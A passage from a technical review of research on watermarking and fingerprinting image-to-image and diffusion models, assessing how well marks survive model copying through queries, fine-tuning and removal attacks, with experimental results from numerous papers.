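The edge-aligned watermark did far better. The extractor recovered the colour from between 95% and 99% of the outputs of eight surrogates, and from 57% for the ninth, a U-Net trained with perceptual loss alone. Even 57% is far above the chance rate for a random colour, but the extractor might not return random colours for the outputs of a model that was not a copy.

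Reading the edge colour also depended on the second stage, but less than reading the fixed logo did. When the copier made no random changes, the first-stage extractor read the colour from 45% to 84% of the outputs of the four squared-loss surrogates, but read the logo from none. It read the colour from 98% or 99% of outputs when the surrogate used an adversarial loss, and from 0% when it used perceptual loss alone. When the copier cropped and rotated images, the rate never exceeded 2%. An owner who skips the second stage would therefore miss the mark in almost every output of a realistic copy, even though the fine-tuned extractor can detect it.

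The more robust watermark alters the images more, typically by about 3.3 grey levels, compared with 2.6 for the fixed logo in 2020. It is also harder to train. When the group introduced all the random changes and losses at once, the colours of the marked images drifted visibly, so they added the changes one at a time and the adversarial loss last.

The group then tried copiers who set out to remove the mark:

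- **Distorted training images.** The copier adds noise, blur, colour shifts or style transfer to a tenth or half of her training pairs. Extraction stayed between 98% and 100%.
- **Fine-tuning on clean pairs.** The copier continues training her surrogate on an equally large set of unmarked pairs. Extraction fell to 78%. A copier with that many clean pairs could also have used them to train a model of her own.
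- **An adversary against the mark.** The copier has unmarked images that do not match her inputs, and trains her surrogate against a discriminator that separates marked from unmarked images. Extraction fell to 43%, but the surrogate's typical error rose from about 6 grey levels to 9.

None of these attacks eliminated the mark, and the most effective one made the copy noticeably worse. A rate of 43% is still useful to an owner, because she can check as many outputs as she can obtain. But the attacks were not tailored to the watermark's design. A copier who knew that the mark followed the outlines could concentrate on changing the colours there.

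The group also applied the method to rib removal and to a model that turns photographs of faces into pencil portraits. For the portraits, they hid the colour in the eyes instead of along the edges. They illustrated these two tasks with example images, and the rates measured in the main experiments are for rain removal.

### Training the mark into the model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its separate watermark embedder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Watermarking Neural Networks with Watermarked Images*, avoided this by training the model itself to produce marked images. They trained it jointly with the extractor, using one loss term for the model's ordinary task and another for the watermark. The extractor needs a secret key, and they trained it to return nothing when given wrong keys that differ from the right one in at most eight bits.

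They tried five tasks: colouring line drawings (which they call paint transfer), image editing, fourfold super-resolution, colourisation of photographs, and semantic segmentation, which outputs a map of the objects in a scene. For all five, the extractor read the outputs of the owner's own model. By robustness they meant that the mark survived cropping and added noise, which does not show whether a surrogate would learn the mark.

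The watermark's effect on image quality varied by task. In the paper's examples with a hidden QR code, the structural similarity between marked and unmarked outputs (1 means identical) was 0.975 for colourisation, 0.965 for super-resolution and 0.809 for segmentation. With a colour picture as the watermark, the segmentation score fell to 0.718. Part of the difference between outputs may not come from the watermark, because separately trained models rarely produce identical outputs.

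Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar merger for X-rays, with a single network that removed the ribs and hid the logo. The merged network protects against someone who takes the weights, but its image quality is somewhat lower. Its typical error was about 15 grey levels, compared with 13 for a network that only removed ribs.

### The 2023 work on high-frequency artefacts

In *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts*, a different group (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined where these marks sit in an image. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Averaged over many images, the fine end of the spectrum showed a grid in pictures marked by the 2021 framework and by Wu and colleagues' method. A fainter grid was present before marking, because networks leave such traces whenever they shrink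 and enlarge images.

The grid reveals the watermark and also suggests a way to remove it. The group kept the coarser 196 by 196 block of coefficients out of 256 by 256 and set the rest to zero. For a hidden black-and-white logo in paint transfer, the share of correctly read bits fell from 99.7% to 47%, no better than guessing, with the 2021 framework, and from 99.7% to 58% with Wu and colleagues' method. With the new embedder, which smooths the image inside its own layers to avoid creating the grid, the share was still 99.98%. Results for style transfer were similar.

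This comparison does not isolate the effect of the smoothing. The new method also used training images that the group had shrunk to as little as 128 pixels across and then enlarged, which destroys much of the same fine detail as smoothing. An owner of the older system could also train it on such images.

The filtering test used the owner's outputs, but a copier could also filter every image before training a surrogate, which would then have little of the fixed pattern to learn. The group did not try this attack. The high extraction rates from 2020 and 2021 came from surrogates trained on unfiltered images, so they do not show whether the watermark would survive it.

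The group tested their own method on paint transfer and style transfer, using both the owner's model and surrogates. On the owner's model, the extractor recovered every watermark in both tasks. On surrogates, it succeeded for 99.6% to 100% of paint-transfer images and 99.1% to 100% of style-transfer images. Success required fewer than one wrong bit in 2,000 for a black-and-white logo, a stricter criterion than a correlation of 0.95.

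These surrogates include style-transfer models, for which the loss argument gives less reason to expect success. But all six losses tested included a squared or absolute pixel difference, sometimes with perceptual and adversarial terms added. The owner's model also gave one fixed output for each input, so the copier's task was as well defined as rain removal. The results therefore show that a style-transfer model's watermark can pass to a copy trained with a pixel loss, but they don't cover copies trained without one.

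The 2023 design adds a control to the earlier framework. In its second stage, the owner trains two surrogates, one on marked outputs and one on unmarked outputs. The extractor learns to return the watermark from the first surrogate's images and noise from the second's, so it cannot rely on the general look of a copied model's images. The reported success rates are for surrogates of the marked model. An owner going to court would also want the false-positive rate for surrogates of the unmarked model.

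### Test conditions that favoured the owner

The surrogates in these experiments closely resembled the one used to train the extractor. In the 2020 and 2021 tests, the training surrogate was a U-Net with squared loss, and the others differed from it in architecture or loss, but not both. The 2023 tests followed the same plan, and the U-Net they varied most had the same design as the training surrogates. In the 2020 rain-removal test, the copier's and owner's photographs came from the same collection, and the same program added the rain. The structure-consistency tests improved on this by using COCO photographs, but the artificial rain was the same.

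Every copier also trained on matched pairs. That is realistic for someone who queries a service, since each query produces an input and its output, but she could ignore the pairing. Unpaired methods such as CycleGAN learn from separate collections of inputs and outputs, without comparing any output pixel by pixel with a target. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on paired tasks because paired data are harder and more expensive to collect. Their results provide little evidence about a copier who uses an unpaired method, because such methods lack the loss that makes a surrogate reproduce the mark.

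The 2023 tests used images of 256 by 256 pixels, whereas a 12-megapixel photograph has about 180 times as many pixels. Developers usually train on small crops of images that large because whole ones need too much memory. Someone copying a full-size photo service would therefore probably crop at random, and cropping erased the fixed logo. The edge-aligned results are the better guide to that case, although none of these experiments used full-size images.

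### The framework in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the framework, mostly as a system to attack and defend. An and colleagues built their 2025 defence on it, using greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels for two tasks, rain removal and style transfer. The follow-up, *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026), uses colour images and replaces style transfer with text-to-image generation. It describes the framework as the state of the art in box-free watermarking.

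In both papers, the owner lets outsiders submit images to her extractor. By submitting many slightly different images, an attacker can estimate how each pixel affects the extractor's output. The attacker uses these estimates to train a remover, a network that changes a marked image as little as possible while making the extractor return a blank. To make the test harder for the defence, An and colleagues gave the attacker the exact gradients instead of estimates. Without a defence, the remover left nearly blank extractions in both tasks. It changed the rain-removal images by only about 3 grey levels and the generated images by about 8.

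A copier could clean her training pairs this way and then train a surrogate that would not learn the watermark. The proposed shields prevent this by slightly altering the extractor's answers, its input or one of its internal layers, so that the gradients mislead the remover. With the shields, the watermark survived in every setting tested. They do not help against an attacker who trains a stand-in for the extractor and never uses the real one's gradients. These experiments measure only removal from images, and the 2026 paper relies on the 2021 results for the claim that a surrogate inherits the mark.

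*NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports copying experiments on a different kind of watermark, which leaves both the model and its ordinary outputs unmarked. A small network turns the owner's secret key into a picture, the model processes that picture, and a decoder turns the result into a logo. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the same picture. The score is the logo's correlation with the right key minus its correlation with a wrong one, and a score above 0.5 counts as a match.

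Two restoration models were each copied with a U-Net. The first, AODnet, is a haze-removal network with only about 2,000 parameters. It was protected in six ways, and the six copies scored between 0.60 and 0.71. The second, OneRestore, is a transformer, and its copy scored 0.84. These surrogates differed from the owner's models much more than the surrogates in the earlier tests did, but they still carried the watermark.

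This result is surprising because the method depends on special inputs that the copier never sends. The probable explanation is that the decoder reads the unmodified model's natural response to a strange picture, not an unusual response planted by the owner, and a close copy responds in much the same way. Across all tasks, verification succeeded for 10 of the 12 copies that the group considered good enough to count.

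*T2S* (2026), a more conventional trigger-based method, adopts the rehearsal idea. It trains a simulated stolen model, measures how badly that model responds to the triggers, and uses the error to adjust the watermark in the owner's model so that more of it passes to a copy. The earlier framework uses its practice surrogate to improve only the extractor.

An and colleagues also tested a model that was not a copy, a version of OneRestore they trained independently on another dataset. When they gave it the owner's secret picture, the extracted logo had a correlation of 0.458 with the true one, compared with 0.866 for the protected model. Other versions saved late in the protected model's training scored between 0.56 and 0.68. The independent model scored clearly below the protected model but much closer to those related versions, and testing one independent model cannot establish a false-positive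 rate.

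## Experiments on copying style-transfer and super-resolution models

Copies of restoration models usually inherited a watermark that was in every output, and an owner could read it if she had first practised on a copy she made herself. Szyller and colleagues were much more pessimistic about style transfer and super-resolution. Their 2021 paper, revised in 2023, concludes that existing watermarking methods "do not extend to image translation models". But they did not test the kind of watermark that had worked for restoration.

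### Three models and their copies

The group built its own versions of the models to be copied. A website that turns selfies into anime portraits forbids reverse engineering, so the group trained UGATIT, the design the site had disclosed, on the same 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces. Its photo-to-Monet model was a CycleGAN trained on 1,193 paintings and 7,038 photographs. Both designs learn from unmatched pictures, which suits the Monet task because no Monet versions of the photographs exist. The group trained the super-resolution model, SRGAN, on 800 matched pairs to enlarge pictures fourfold.

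The copier knew what each model did but not how the owner had built it, and she had no Monet paintings or anime faces of her own. She sent each model photographs from other public collections and trained a surrogate on the pairs of inputs and outputs. For both style-transfer tasks she used Pix2Pix, which learns from matched pairs like these. For super-resolution she used SRResNet, which resembles the owner's design.

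For super-resolution, the group measured the structural similarity between each enlarged picture and the original large image. Style transfer has no single correct output to compare against, so they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a recognition network finds in two sets of images. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. The table gives the scores on benchmark images that neither model had trained on.

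| Task | Copier's queries | Measure | Owner's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie to anime | 162,770 | FID to anime faces | 56.1 | 69.4 |
| Photo to Monet | 14,034 | FID to Monet paintings | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| Fourfold super-resolution | 2,650 | Structural similarity to original | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The surrogates were slightly worse than the originals on these images. The gap was much wider on 100 selfies from the owner's dataset, 69 against 109. On super-resolution images from the owner's dataset, the surrogate had higher structural similarity than the original, 0.80 against 0.74.

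Because such scores may not match what people see, the group also asked 125 volunteers to rate style-transfer results from 1 to 5. For each task, the volunteers saw 20 photographs with their restyled versions, ten from the owner's model and ten from the surrogate, in random order. The anime portraits averaged 3.11 for the owner's model and 3.08 for the surrogate. The imitation Monets averaged 3.20 and 2.91, a statistically significant difference. The group had decided to count two models as equivalent if their means differed by less than 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point, and both tasks met this test. Half a point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but a customer might well accept either surrogate.

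Copying was also cheap. The selfie surrogate stopped improving after about half the queries and the Monet surrogate after three-quarters, while the super-resolution surrogate was still improving at the end. At the $0.016 per image that OpenAI charged in January 2023, the group estimated costs of $1,250 for the selfie model, $160 for the Monet model and $50 for the super-resolution model. They called these upper bounds, but some services charge more. *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists one at $0.09 per image, which would raise the super-resolution cost to about $240.

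### The watermarks that failed

Szyller had earlier helped design DAWN, a trigger-based watermark for classifiers. The owner's service returns a wrong label for a small share of each customer's queries and records which ones. A surrogate model trained on these answers learns to reproduce the mistakes, and the owner can later check for them. To adapt DAWN to models that return images, the group altered 0.5% of the pictures sent to the copier. They tried blurring the picture, turning it monochrome and printing text on it.

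None of the three alterations worked. The surrogates learned their task but did not return altered pictures for the recorded queries. Traces of the alterations were visible after 5 to 10 passes through the training data but disappeared with further training.

The squared-loss argument predicts this. Suppose the printed text changes a pixel by 200 grey levels in one picture out of 200, and nothing in the input shows which pictures will have text. The best output under squared loss is the average target, which moves by only one grey level. Under absolute loss, the best output does not move at all. A surrogate could reproduce the text only by memorising the individual queries that produced it. If the 0.5% applied to the full set of queries, there were about 814 such queries for the selfie model, 70 for the Monet model and 13 for super-resolution.

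The group's other attempt was closer to a box-free watermark. Yu and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a generator trained on invisibly marked images produces marked images. Their method trains an embedder to hide a string of bits in each picture and a detector to read it. Szyller and colleagues tried to use the published code to mark every picture that the copier received. But the embedder either collapsed and produced random pixels or left no readable message, so the detector got 50% of the bits right. They contacted Yu and colleagues but could not resolve the problem.

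This second failure provides little evidence about copying, because a surrogate cannot learn a message that the embedder failed to embed. To test inheritance, the group would have needed high bit accuracy on the owner's marked outputs and then a measurement on the surrogate's. The 50% is the only detection score in the paper, with no breakdown by task or between the owner's and the surrogate's outputs.

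The paper also does not show whether other settings would have helped. All three visible alterations failed, but the group used a single rate of 0.5% and reported no tests with different embedding strengths or message lengths.

The conclusion about watermarking therefore depends on one finding, that surrogates ignored rare and unpredictable alterations. This is good evidence against DAWN-style triggers for image-to-image models, but it does not cover the box-free framework. The group mentions that framework only among related work, and set it aside because they thought it assumed that the copier would use particular data. The structure-consistency tests count against this objection, because the copier in those tests used a different collection of photographs. The 2023 experiments on high-frequency artefacts also found watermarks in the outputs of copied style-transfer models.

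The group also tested a defence that added adversarial noise to every output to disrupt the surrogate's training. They computed the noise with the owner's discriminator, and it had no effect on the copier's discriminator, so the surrogate trained normally. The paper does not report whether the noise reappeared in the surrogate's outputs, the result that would matter for a watermark.

### Possible reasons for the difference

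The most likely reason is the share of outputs that carried the mark, which was 100% in the main restoration tests and 0.5% in the DAWN-style tests. In rain removal, mixing in 10% unmarked pairs did not reduce successful extractions, and mixing in 50% reduced them by about a third. Zhang and colleagues did not test anything close to 99.5% unmarked, the share in the DAWN-style tests. Nobody has compared marking a few outputs with marking all of them on the same style-transfer model.

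Another possible reason, that style transfer changes its input more than restoration does, does not fit the results. Super-resolution keeps every object in place, yet the DAWN-style triggers failed there too, and the watermarks in the 2023 tests survived copying in style transfer. Isolating this factor would require keeping the watermark, surrogate and loss the same and changing only the task. The 2023 tests came closest, with nearly identical results for colouring line drawings and for style transfer, but both tasks alter the picture substantially.

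Changing only the surrogate's loss affected Zhang and colleagues' rain-removal results, but the loss cannot explain Szyller and colleagues' style-transfer results. Their surrogates used Pix2Pix, which combines an adversarial loss with a term that compares each output with its matched target, so training directly encouraged them to reproduce whatever was predictable in the owner's outputs.

When a surrogate matches the original model poorly, training could still put less pressure on it to reproduce a faint watermark. In the super-resolution tests, the two models' outputs typically differed by about 15 to 24 grey levels, compared with about 6 in rain removal. With differences that large, leaving out a watermark of 2 grey levels would raise the squared loss by only 1% or 2%. This calculation is suggestive, but Szyller and colleagues had no working watermark of that kind to test it with.

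Mi and colleagues suggest that such copies can be inaccurate because the copier's photographs differ from those the owner trained on. The owner's model handles some of them badly, and the surrogate learns to copy those mistakes. When training the surrogate, they added a loss term that compares the fine detail in its output with that in the owner's model's output. They also used an optimiser that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, which discourages overfitting. With these changes, the surrogates got better at converting horses to zebras, imitating Van Gogh's paintings and enlarging anime pictures.

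These experiments did not test watermarks, but their changes to surrogate training could affect different marks in opposite ways. A loss on fine detail should push a surrogate to copy a faint pattern that is in every output, such as a box-free watermark. An optimiser that discourages overfitting should make rare triggers even harder to memorise. If so, someone who used both changes to train a better surrogate would also be more likely to copy a box-free watermark into it.

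Random changes to the training images are the best-tested explanation, though only for rain removal, where they erased the fixed logo. Szyller and colleagues tried four such changes one at a time, but measured only the quality of the copies. Mirror flips and rotations of 5 degrees improved some surrogates trained on few pairs. For a Monet surrogate with half the data, flipping lowered the FID from 81 to 76. Random cropping left the average Monet score unchanged and made the selfie surrogates worse, raising the FID from 174 to 207 with a quarter of the data.

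Whether a copier crops images may therefore depend on the task. Someone copying a face filter has a reason not to crop, so their copy might keep a fixed watermark. Flipping would damage the watermark less than cropping. If half of the images are flipped at random, the average target contains the average of the pattern and its mirror image. This is weaker than the original pattern but still the same in every picture.

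Zhang and colleagues always combined resizing with cropping and rotation, so there is no separate result for resizing. For super-resolution, the training images may matter more. Szyller and colleagues did not try random cropping on super-resolution because the images were already small. If a copier cuts small training images from random places in larger marked pictures, a fixed pattern will average out as it does in rain removal. This is a conjecture, since no experiment has tested a box-free watermark on super-resolution this way.

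The extractor's training data also mattered in restoration, where Zhang and colleagues usually had to fine-tune the extractor on a surrogate's outputs. In the structure-consistency tests, the extractor needed this fine-tuning even though they had already trained it on marked images rotated by up to 90 degrees, cropped to various sizes, and shrunk to half or enlarged to double. Szyller and colleagues do not describe any such step for their hidden message. Fine-tuning might have been needed later, but it could not have recovered a message that their embedder never wrote into the images.

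### Fingerprints of unmodified models

An owner who cannot rely on a watermark can look in a suspected copy for behaviour that her model already has. This is called fingerprinting, though Yu and colleagues use the word for a hidden message. It adds nothing to the model or its ordinary outputs, so it doesn't reduce image quality, and an owner can use it on a model she has already released.

*Fingerprinting Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to identify copied models using 100 photographs with changes too faint to see. The owner optimises these changes so that her model's outputs look normal but a separate classifier gives them the wrong labels. For example, the model turns a horse into an ordinary-looking zebra, which the classifier calls a horse. To check a suspect model, a trusted third party runs the 100 photographs through it.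 The model counts as a match if at least 80% of its outputs get the expected wrong label.

The simplest version leaves the classifier as it is. A second fine-tunes the classifier to recognise the protected model's outputs, and a third adds losses that separate these outputs from normal ones. The table shows the share of matching labels for the protected model and for two others trained for the same task. The horse-to-zebra models were CycleGANs that differed only in batch size and random seed. The super-resolution models, which double the size of a picture, had different designs.

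| Version | Horse to zebra, protected | Horse to zebra, others | Super-resolution, protected | Super-resolution, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 88% | 44% and 51% | 100% | 45% and 56% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 97% | 30% and 41% | 100% | 49% and 73% |
| Fine-tuned with further losses | 97% | 27% and 38% | 100% | 35% and 48% |

Every protected model passed and every other model in the table failed, but the others still scored 35% to 73%. The super-resolution classifier has 1,000 labels, so a random label would match only about once in a thousand times. The high scores mean that unrelated models respond to the altered photographs in much the same way. On a third task, changing features such as hair colour in portraits, one independently trained model with the same design and training data as the protected model scored 83% with the second version, which would have wrongly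 accused its owner of copying. It scored 69% with the third version.

The third party needs only the owner's photographs and classifier and the ability to query the suspect model. The owner registers the photographs and classifier in advance with a timestamp, so a thief who later makes a fingerprint for the stolen model will have a later date. The fingerprints mostly survived fine-tuning and pruning of the weights, but Li and colleagues excluded copying through queries from their threat model. They considered it expensive, easy to prevent by adding a little noise to the outputs, and unproven for image-to-image models. Szyller and colleagues' experiments show that it works on image-to-image models and suggest that expense is a weak objection.

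It is uncertain whether a surrogate would match. The retrained CycleGANs had the same design and task as the protected one, and with the third version they matched on at most 38% of the photographs. A surrogate might score higher because it learns from the protected model's outputs, but it would have to reach 80%. The method also does not suit diffusion models. They take many steps to produce a picture, so optimising the photographs requires too much computation. Their outputs can also vary at random between queries.

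For restoration models and super-resolution, Quan, Teng and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting Deep Image Restoration Models*, derive a "critical image" from the model itself. Let M be the model and D the damage it repairs, such as added noise or a reduction in size. Starting from random pixels, the owner searches for the image X that minimises

‖X − M(D(X))‖² − λ‖∇X‖₁.

The first term is small when the model can recover X after the damage. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which are less common in natural photographs. The model restores the resulting image well, although it looks nothing like a photograph. In practice, the image is a texture whose colours and shapes vary from model to model. The verifier also computes such an image for the suspect model, then compares the two images using a 30-number summary of their colours and textures.

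The group tested six denoising models and six super-resolution models. No two different models came close enough to count as a match, and every model still matched itself after moderate changes to its weights. The group could also tell apart six versions of one denoising model trained on different data. However, the distance between the closest two denoising models was only 1.11 times the threshold, and the distance between the closest two super-resolution models was 1.9 times. The three sets gave 45 comparisons between different models. Even if these had been independent, the absence of false matches would show only that the false-positive rate was below about 6%.

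This fingerprint is harder to verify because the search takes 5,000 steps, each of which needs the gradient of the suspect model's output with respect to its input. Quan and colleagues therefore class the method as white-box. A court might order a company to provide access to these gradients, but a public website does not offer it. Quan and colleagues did not test surrogates. There is reason to doubt that the fingerprint would survive in one, because changing the training data alone changed the texture, and a copier's surrogate has different training data and often a different design.

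### A watermark that leaves the model unchanged

*NWaaS*, the 2025 proposal that produced the dehazing and OneRestore copying results, combines features of fingerprinting and watermarking. The owner trains one network to turn her key into a picture for the unmodified model, and a decoder to read her logo from the response. A decoder trained only for this would learn to return the logo whatever it received, so An and colleagues add two loss terms of the form

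1 / (‖m̂ − m‖² + ε),

where m is the logo, m̂ is what the decoder returns and ε is a small constant. One term applies to wrong keys and the other to ordinary images, and both become large if the decoder returns something close to the logo.

The tests included style transfer, inpainting and a super-resolution model that doubles the size of a picture. Across all tasks, the correlation between the extracted and the true logo was 0.99 in 15 of 16 experiments on the owners' models, above the 0.95 the group requires. These results show that the decoder can read a logo in the output of an unmodified style-transfer or super-resolution model. They do not extend to copies, because the group obtained no usable surrogates for style transfer, super-resolution or inpainting.

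The verifier needs the key, both extra networks and a suspect service that accepts any picture. Some style-transfer models also take a style picture as input, and for these the owner keeps a fixed one as a second secret. A filter that offers customers only its own styles would not accept the owner's style picture. The picture made from the key looks like noise or an abstract design, so a pirate could notice it and refuse to process it more easily than Li and colleagues' nearly normal photographs.

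Because this method leaves the model unchanged, a thief who has the weights can train her own pair of networks around it and extract her own logo. A correlation of 0.99 would then support both her ownership claim and the real owner's, unless the real owner had registered the original key and networks first.

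## Experiments on reusing a model's weights or training on its outputs

When someone reuses a model's weights or trains another model on its outputs, whether the watermark survives depends on which component carries it and whether the new training changes or omits that component.

### One marked decoder for several tasks

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) puts a watermark in the decoder of a latent diffusion model. The decoder produces the final image whether the model is generating a picture from a text prompt, enlarging one or repainting part of one, so a single marked decoder can watermark the results of all these tasks.

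The group first trained an embedder and an extractor in the usual way for pixel watermarks, using 48-bit messages, then discarded the embedder. The extractor's bits on unmarked images were biased and correlated, so they added a final step that removes most of both effects. They then fixed one message and fine-tuned the decoder to rebuild photographs from their encodings. One loss term penalised errors in the extracted message, and another penalised visible differences from the original decoder's images. The fine-tuning took 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one GPU.

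The table gives the average bit accuracy for each task. The combined edit crops the picture to half its area, brightens it and compresses it.

| Task | No further edits | Crop to 10% | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Text-guided editing | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fourfold super-resolution | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Inpainting, whole output kept | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
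| Inpainting, only the masked region replaced | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The two inpainting rows differ in what happens after decoding. If the user keeps the whole output, every pixel comes from the marked decoder, even outside the mask. Many tools instead paste the original pixels back outside the mask. The masks covered between 1% and 50% of the picture, 27% on average, so with pasting, about three-quarters of a typical result never went through the decoder.

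The unmarked pixels around the repainted region probably do more harm than the region's small size, since the extractor recovers 95% of the bits from a tenth of a fully marked picture. The extractor averages the signal over the whole picture before it computes the bits, so a large unmarked area weakens it. Cropping makes the bits even harder to recover when the crop misses the repainted region.

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, detecting a 48-bit message requires 41 correct bits, or 85%. The average of 89% is only slightly higher and covers masks of very different sizes, so images with small repainted areas would often go undetected. A threshold of 33 bits, or 69%, would catch many more of them, but with a false-positive rate of 1%.

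### Fine-tuning the weights

People who adapt a latent diffusion model to a new subject usually retrain the network that generates the encodings and leave the decoder unchanged. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, compared putting the mark in that network with putting it in the decoder. They trained an embedder that changes the encoding instead of the pixels, then fine-tuned either the generative network to produce marked encodings by itself or the decoder to turn ordinary encodings into marked pictures. With the mark in the generative network, the extractor read 99.5% of a 64-bit message from a diffusion model's pictures and 95% from an autoregressive model's.

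To imitate a user with a small collection of pictures, the group fine-tuned both generative networks on 50 unmarked images of a single kind of object, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the bit accuracy after 2,500 steps. The last two columns are estimates of the share of pictures a detector would flag, assuming all bits are equally reliable and independent.

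| Generative network | Learning rate | Bit accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at one-in-a-million FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.00001 | 0.82 | over 99% | 75% |
| Autoregressive | 0.00001 | 0.76 | 98% | 30% |
| Diffusion | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 82% | 6% |
| Autoregressive | 0.0001 | 0.65 | 52% | 1% |

A user who fine-tunes the model only to draw her own dog can therefore weaken the watermark without knowing it is there. An owner who can collect many pictures from the suspect model could still detect the watermark at any of these accuracies, but a platform that checks single uploads at a strict threshold would miss most of the watermarked images made after the faster fine-tuning.

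The same fine-tuning does not affect a mark in the decoder, because it does not change the decoder's weights. However, a user can replace the marked decoder with an unmarked one. Fernandez and colleagues' marked decoder, for instance, derives from an autoencoder that open-source models also use, so a clean version is easy to find. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the generative network when an unmarked decoder is already public, and marking the decoder when the owner expects others to keep fine-tuning the generative network.

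An attacker can also retrain the marked decoder. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to reproduce photographs as closely as possible, without the loss term for the message, and found it hard to lower the bit accuracy much before the pictures showed artefacts. A more effective attack was to average the weights of two decoders, which customers can do if the owner gives each of them a decoder with a different message. The averaged decoder keeps the bits on which the two messages agree and produces random bits elsewhere. Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits, and about 12 of the remaining 24 match by chance, so each customer's message would match about 36 bits. That is well above the 24 expected by chance but usually below the 41 needed for a false-positive rate of one in a million. The group suggests choosing the messages from codes designed to expose such collusion.

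### Marks that tolerate changes to the weights

Many older image-to-image models have no separate decoder to protect. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), such as the CycleGAN that imitates Monet, a single generator both transforms the image and embeds the watermark, so any fine-tuning changes the part that carries the mark. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make the mark tolerate such changes.

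Ordinary training finds weights that give a low watermark loss, but the loss may rise steeply if the weights change slightly. Fei and colleagues looked for a wide, flat region of weights where the loss stays low. At each training step, they made four copies of the generator, added random noise to each copy's weights, and measured how well a fixed extractor read the 100-bit message from the copies' pictures. They updated the generator to lower the copies' average watermark loss, but computed the loss for its ordinary task on the unaltered weights.

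The experiments covered six tasks. The attacks were fine-tuning on the original training data without the watermark loss, pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero), rounding the weights, and adding noise to the weights.

| Task and model | Bit accuracy before | After changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Generating faces, StyleGAN2 | 0.999 | Above 0.80 after 5,000 fine-tuning steps |
| Photo to Monet, CycleGAN | 0.998 | Higher than with two earlier methods |
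| Scenes from layouts, SPADE | 0.968 | 0.20 to 0.30 above an earlier method after noise or pruning |
| Editing faces, StarGAN v2 | 0.999 | At least 0.20 above both earlier methods after fine-tuning |
| Fourfold super-resolution, CFSRCNN | 1.000 | About 0.70 after fine-tuning, above 0.80 with 60% of weights pruned |
| Denoising, MPRNet | 0.999 | About 0.70 after fine-tuning, nearly 1.00 with 60% of weights pruned |

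The gain was clearest for StyleGAN2, where about 100 fine-tuning steps erased the marks of both earlier methods. The width of the flat region affected how well the watermark survived. Bit accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 0.80 to 0.65 with noise a tenth as large, and to 0.58 with noise ten times as large. The group suspects that very large noise pushes the generator's weights too far from their usual values, so that fine-tuning changes them more drastically. The wide flat region also helped against copying through queries, where CycleGAN surrogates kept a bit accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79.

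At a false-positive rate of one in a million, detecting a 100-bit message requires 74 matching bits. If bits fail independently, about 95% of marked pictures pass at an accuracy of 0.80, but only about 22% at 0.70. Even a 1% false-positive rate requires 63 matches, which about 5% of marked pictures would miss at an accuracy of 0.70. The paper claims that this accuracy keeps both false alarms and missed detections below 1%, but it uses a threshold of 60 matches, which by its own formula an unmarked picture reaches nearly 3% of the time.

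Fei and colleagues report that the mark was less robust in the denoising and super-resolution networks than in the GANs, but do not explain why. The training loss may partly explain the difference. Both networks train on squared pixel differences, so any remaining trace of the pattern increases the loss when someone fine-tunes them on unmarked targets. A GAN's discriminator may barely detect the same faint pattern, in which case fine-tuning would not train the generator to remove it.

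The mark also substantially reduced the quality of the super-resolution model's output. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, fell from 25.9 to 23.6 decibels, a rise of about 70% in squared error. The denoising model lost only about half a decibel.

### Triggers and directed attacks

A trigger-based mark appears only in response to secret inputs, so fine-tuning on ordinary pictures does not directly train the model to drop it. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong and colleagues (2021) trained GANs to add a visible logo to the output when the input contains a secret pattern. Fei and colleagues class this as a black-box method, and say such methods have resisted changes to the weights better than earlier box-free marks. Most black-box methods for GANs carry no message, and the owner has to reveal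 her secret inputs when she uses the method.

Tests on Stable Diffusion show that using a secret trigger prompt does not guarantee that a watermark will survive fine-tuning. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned watermarked versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of one in a million. WatermarkDM trains a model to produce a picture chosen in advance when given a secret prompt. SleeperMark also uses a secret prompt, but the model produces an ordinary-looking picture that contains a hidden message. Their own method, Cert-LAS, uses no trigger. It trains the model to produce pictures of an ordinary subject, such as a cat, that look normal but that a private classifier assigns to another class.

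| Watermark | LoRA, 2,000 steps | Celebrity faces, 2,000 steps | Artworks, 2,000 steps | DreamBooth, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| SleeperMark | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Cert-LAS | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

The LoRA column shows results for the largest set of added weights tested. The two middle columns are for fine-tuning all the weights, and DreamBooth is a method for teaching a model one particular subject. WatermarkDM and SleeperMark both use secret prompts, but WatermarkDM disappeared while SleeperMark barely weakened. Cert-LAS survived without using a secret prompt. Survival evidently depends more on what the owner trained the model to do, and how, than on whether a secret prompt triggers that behavior.

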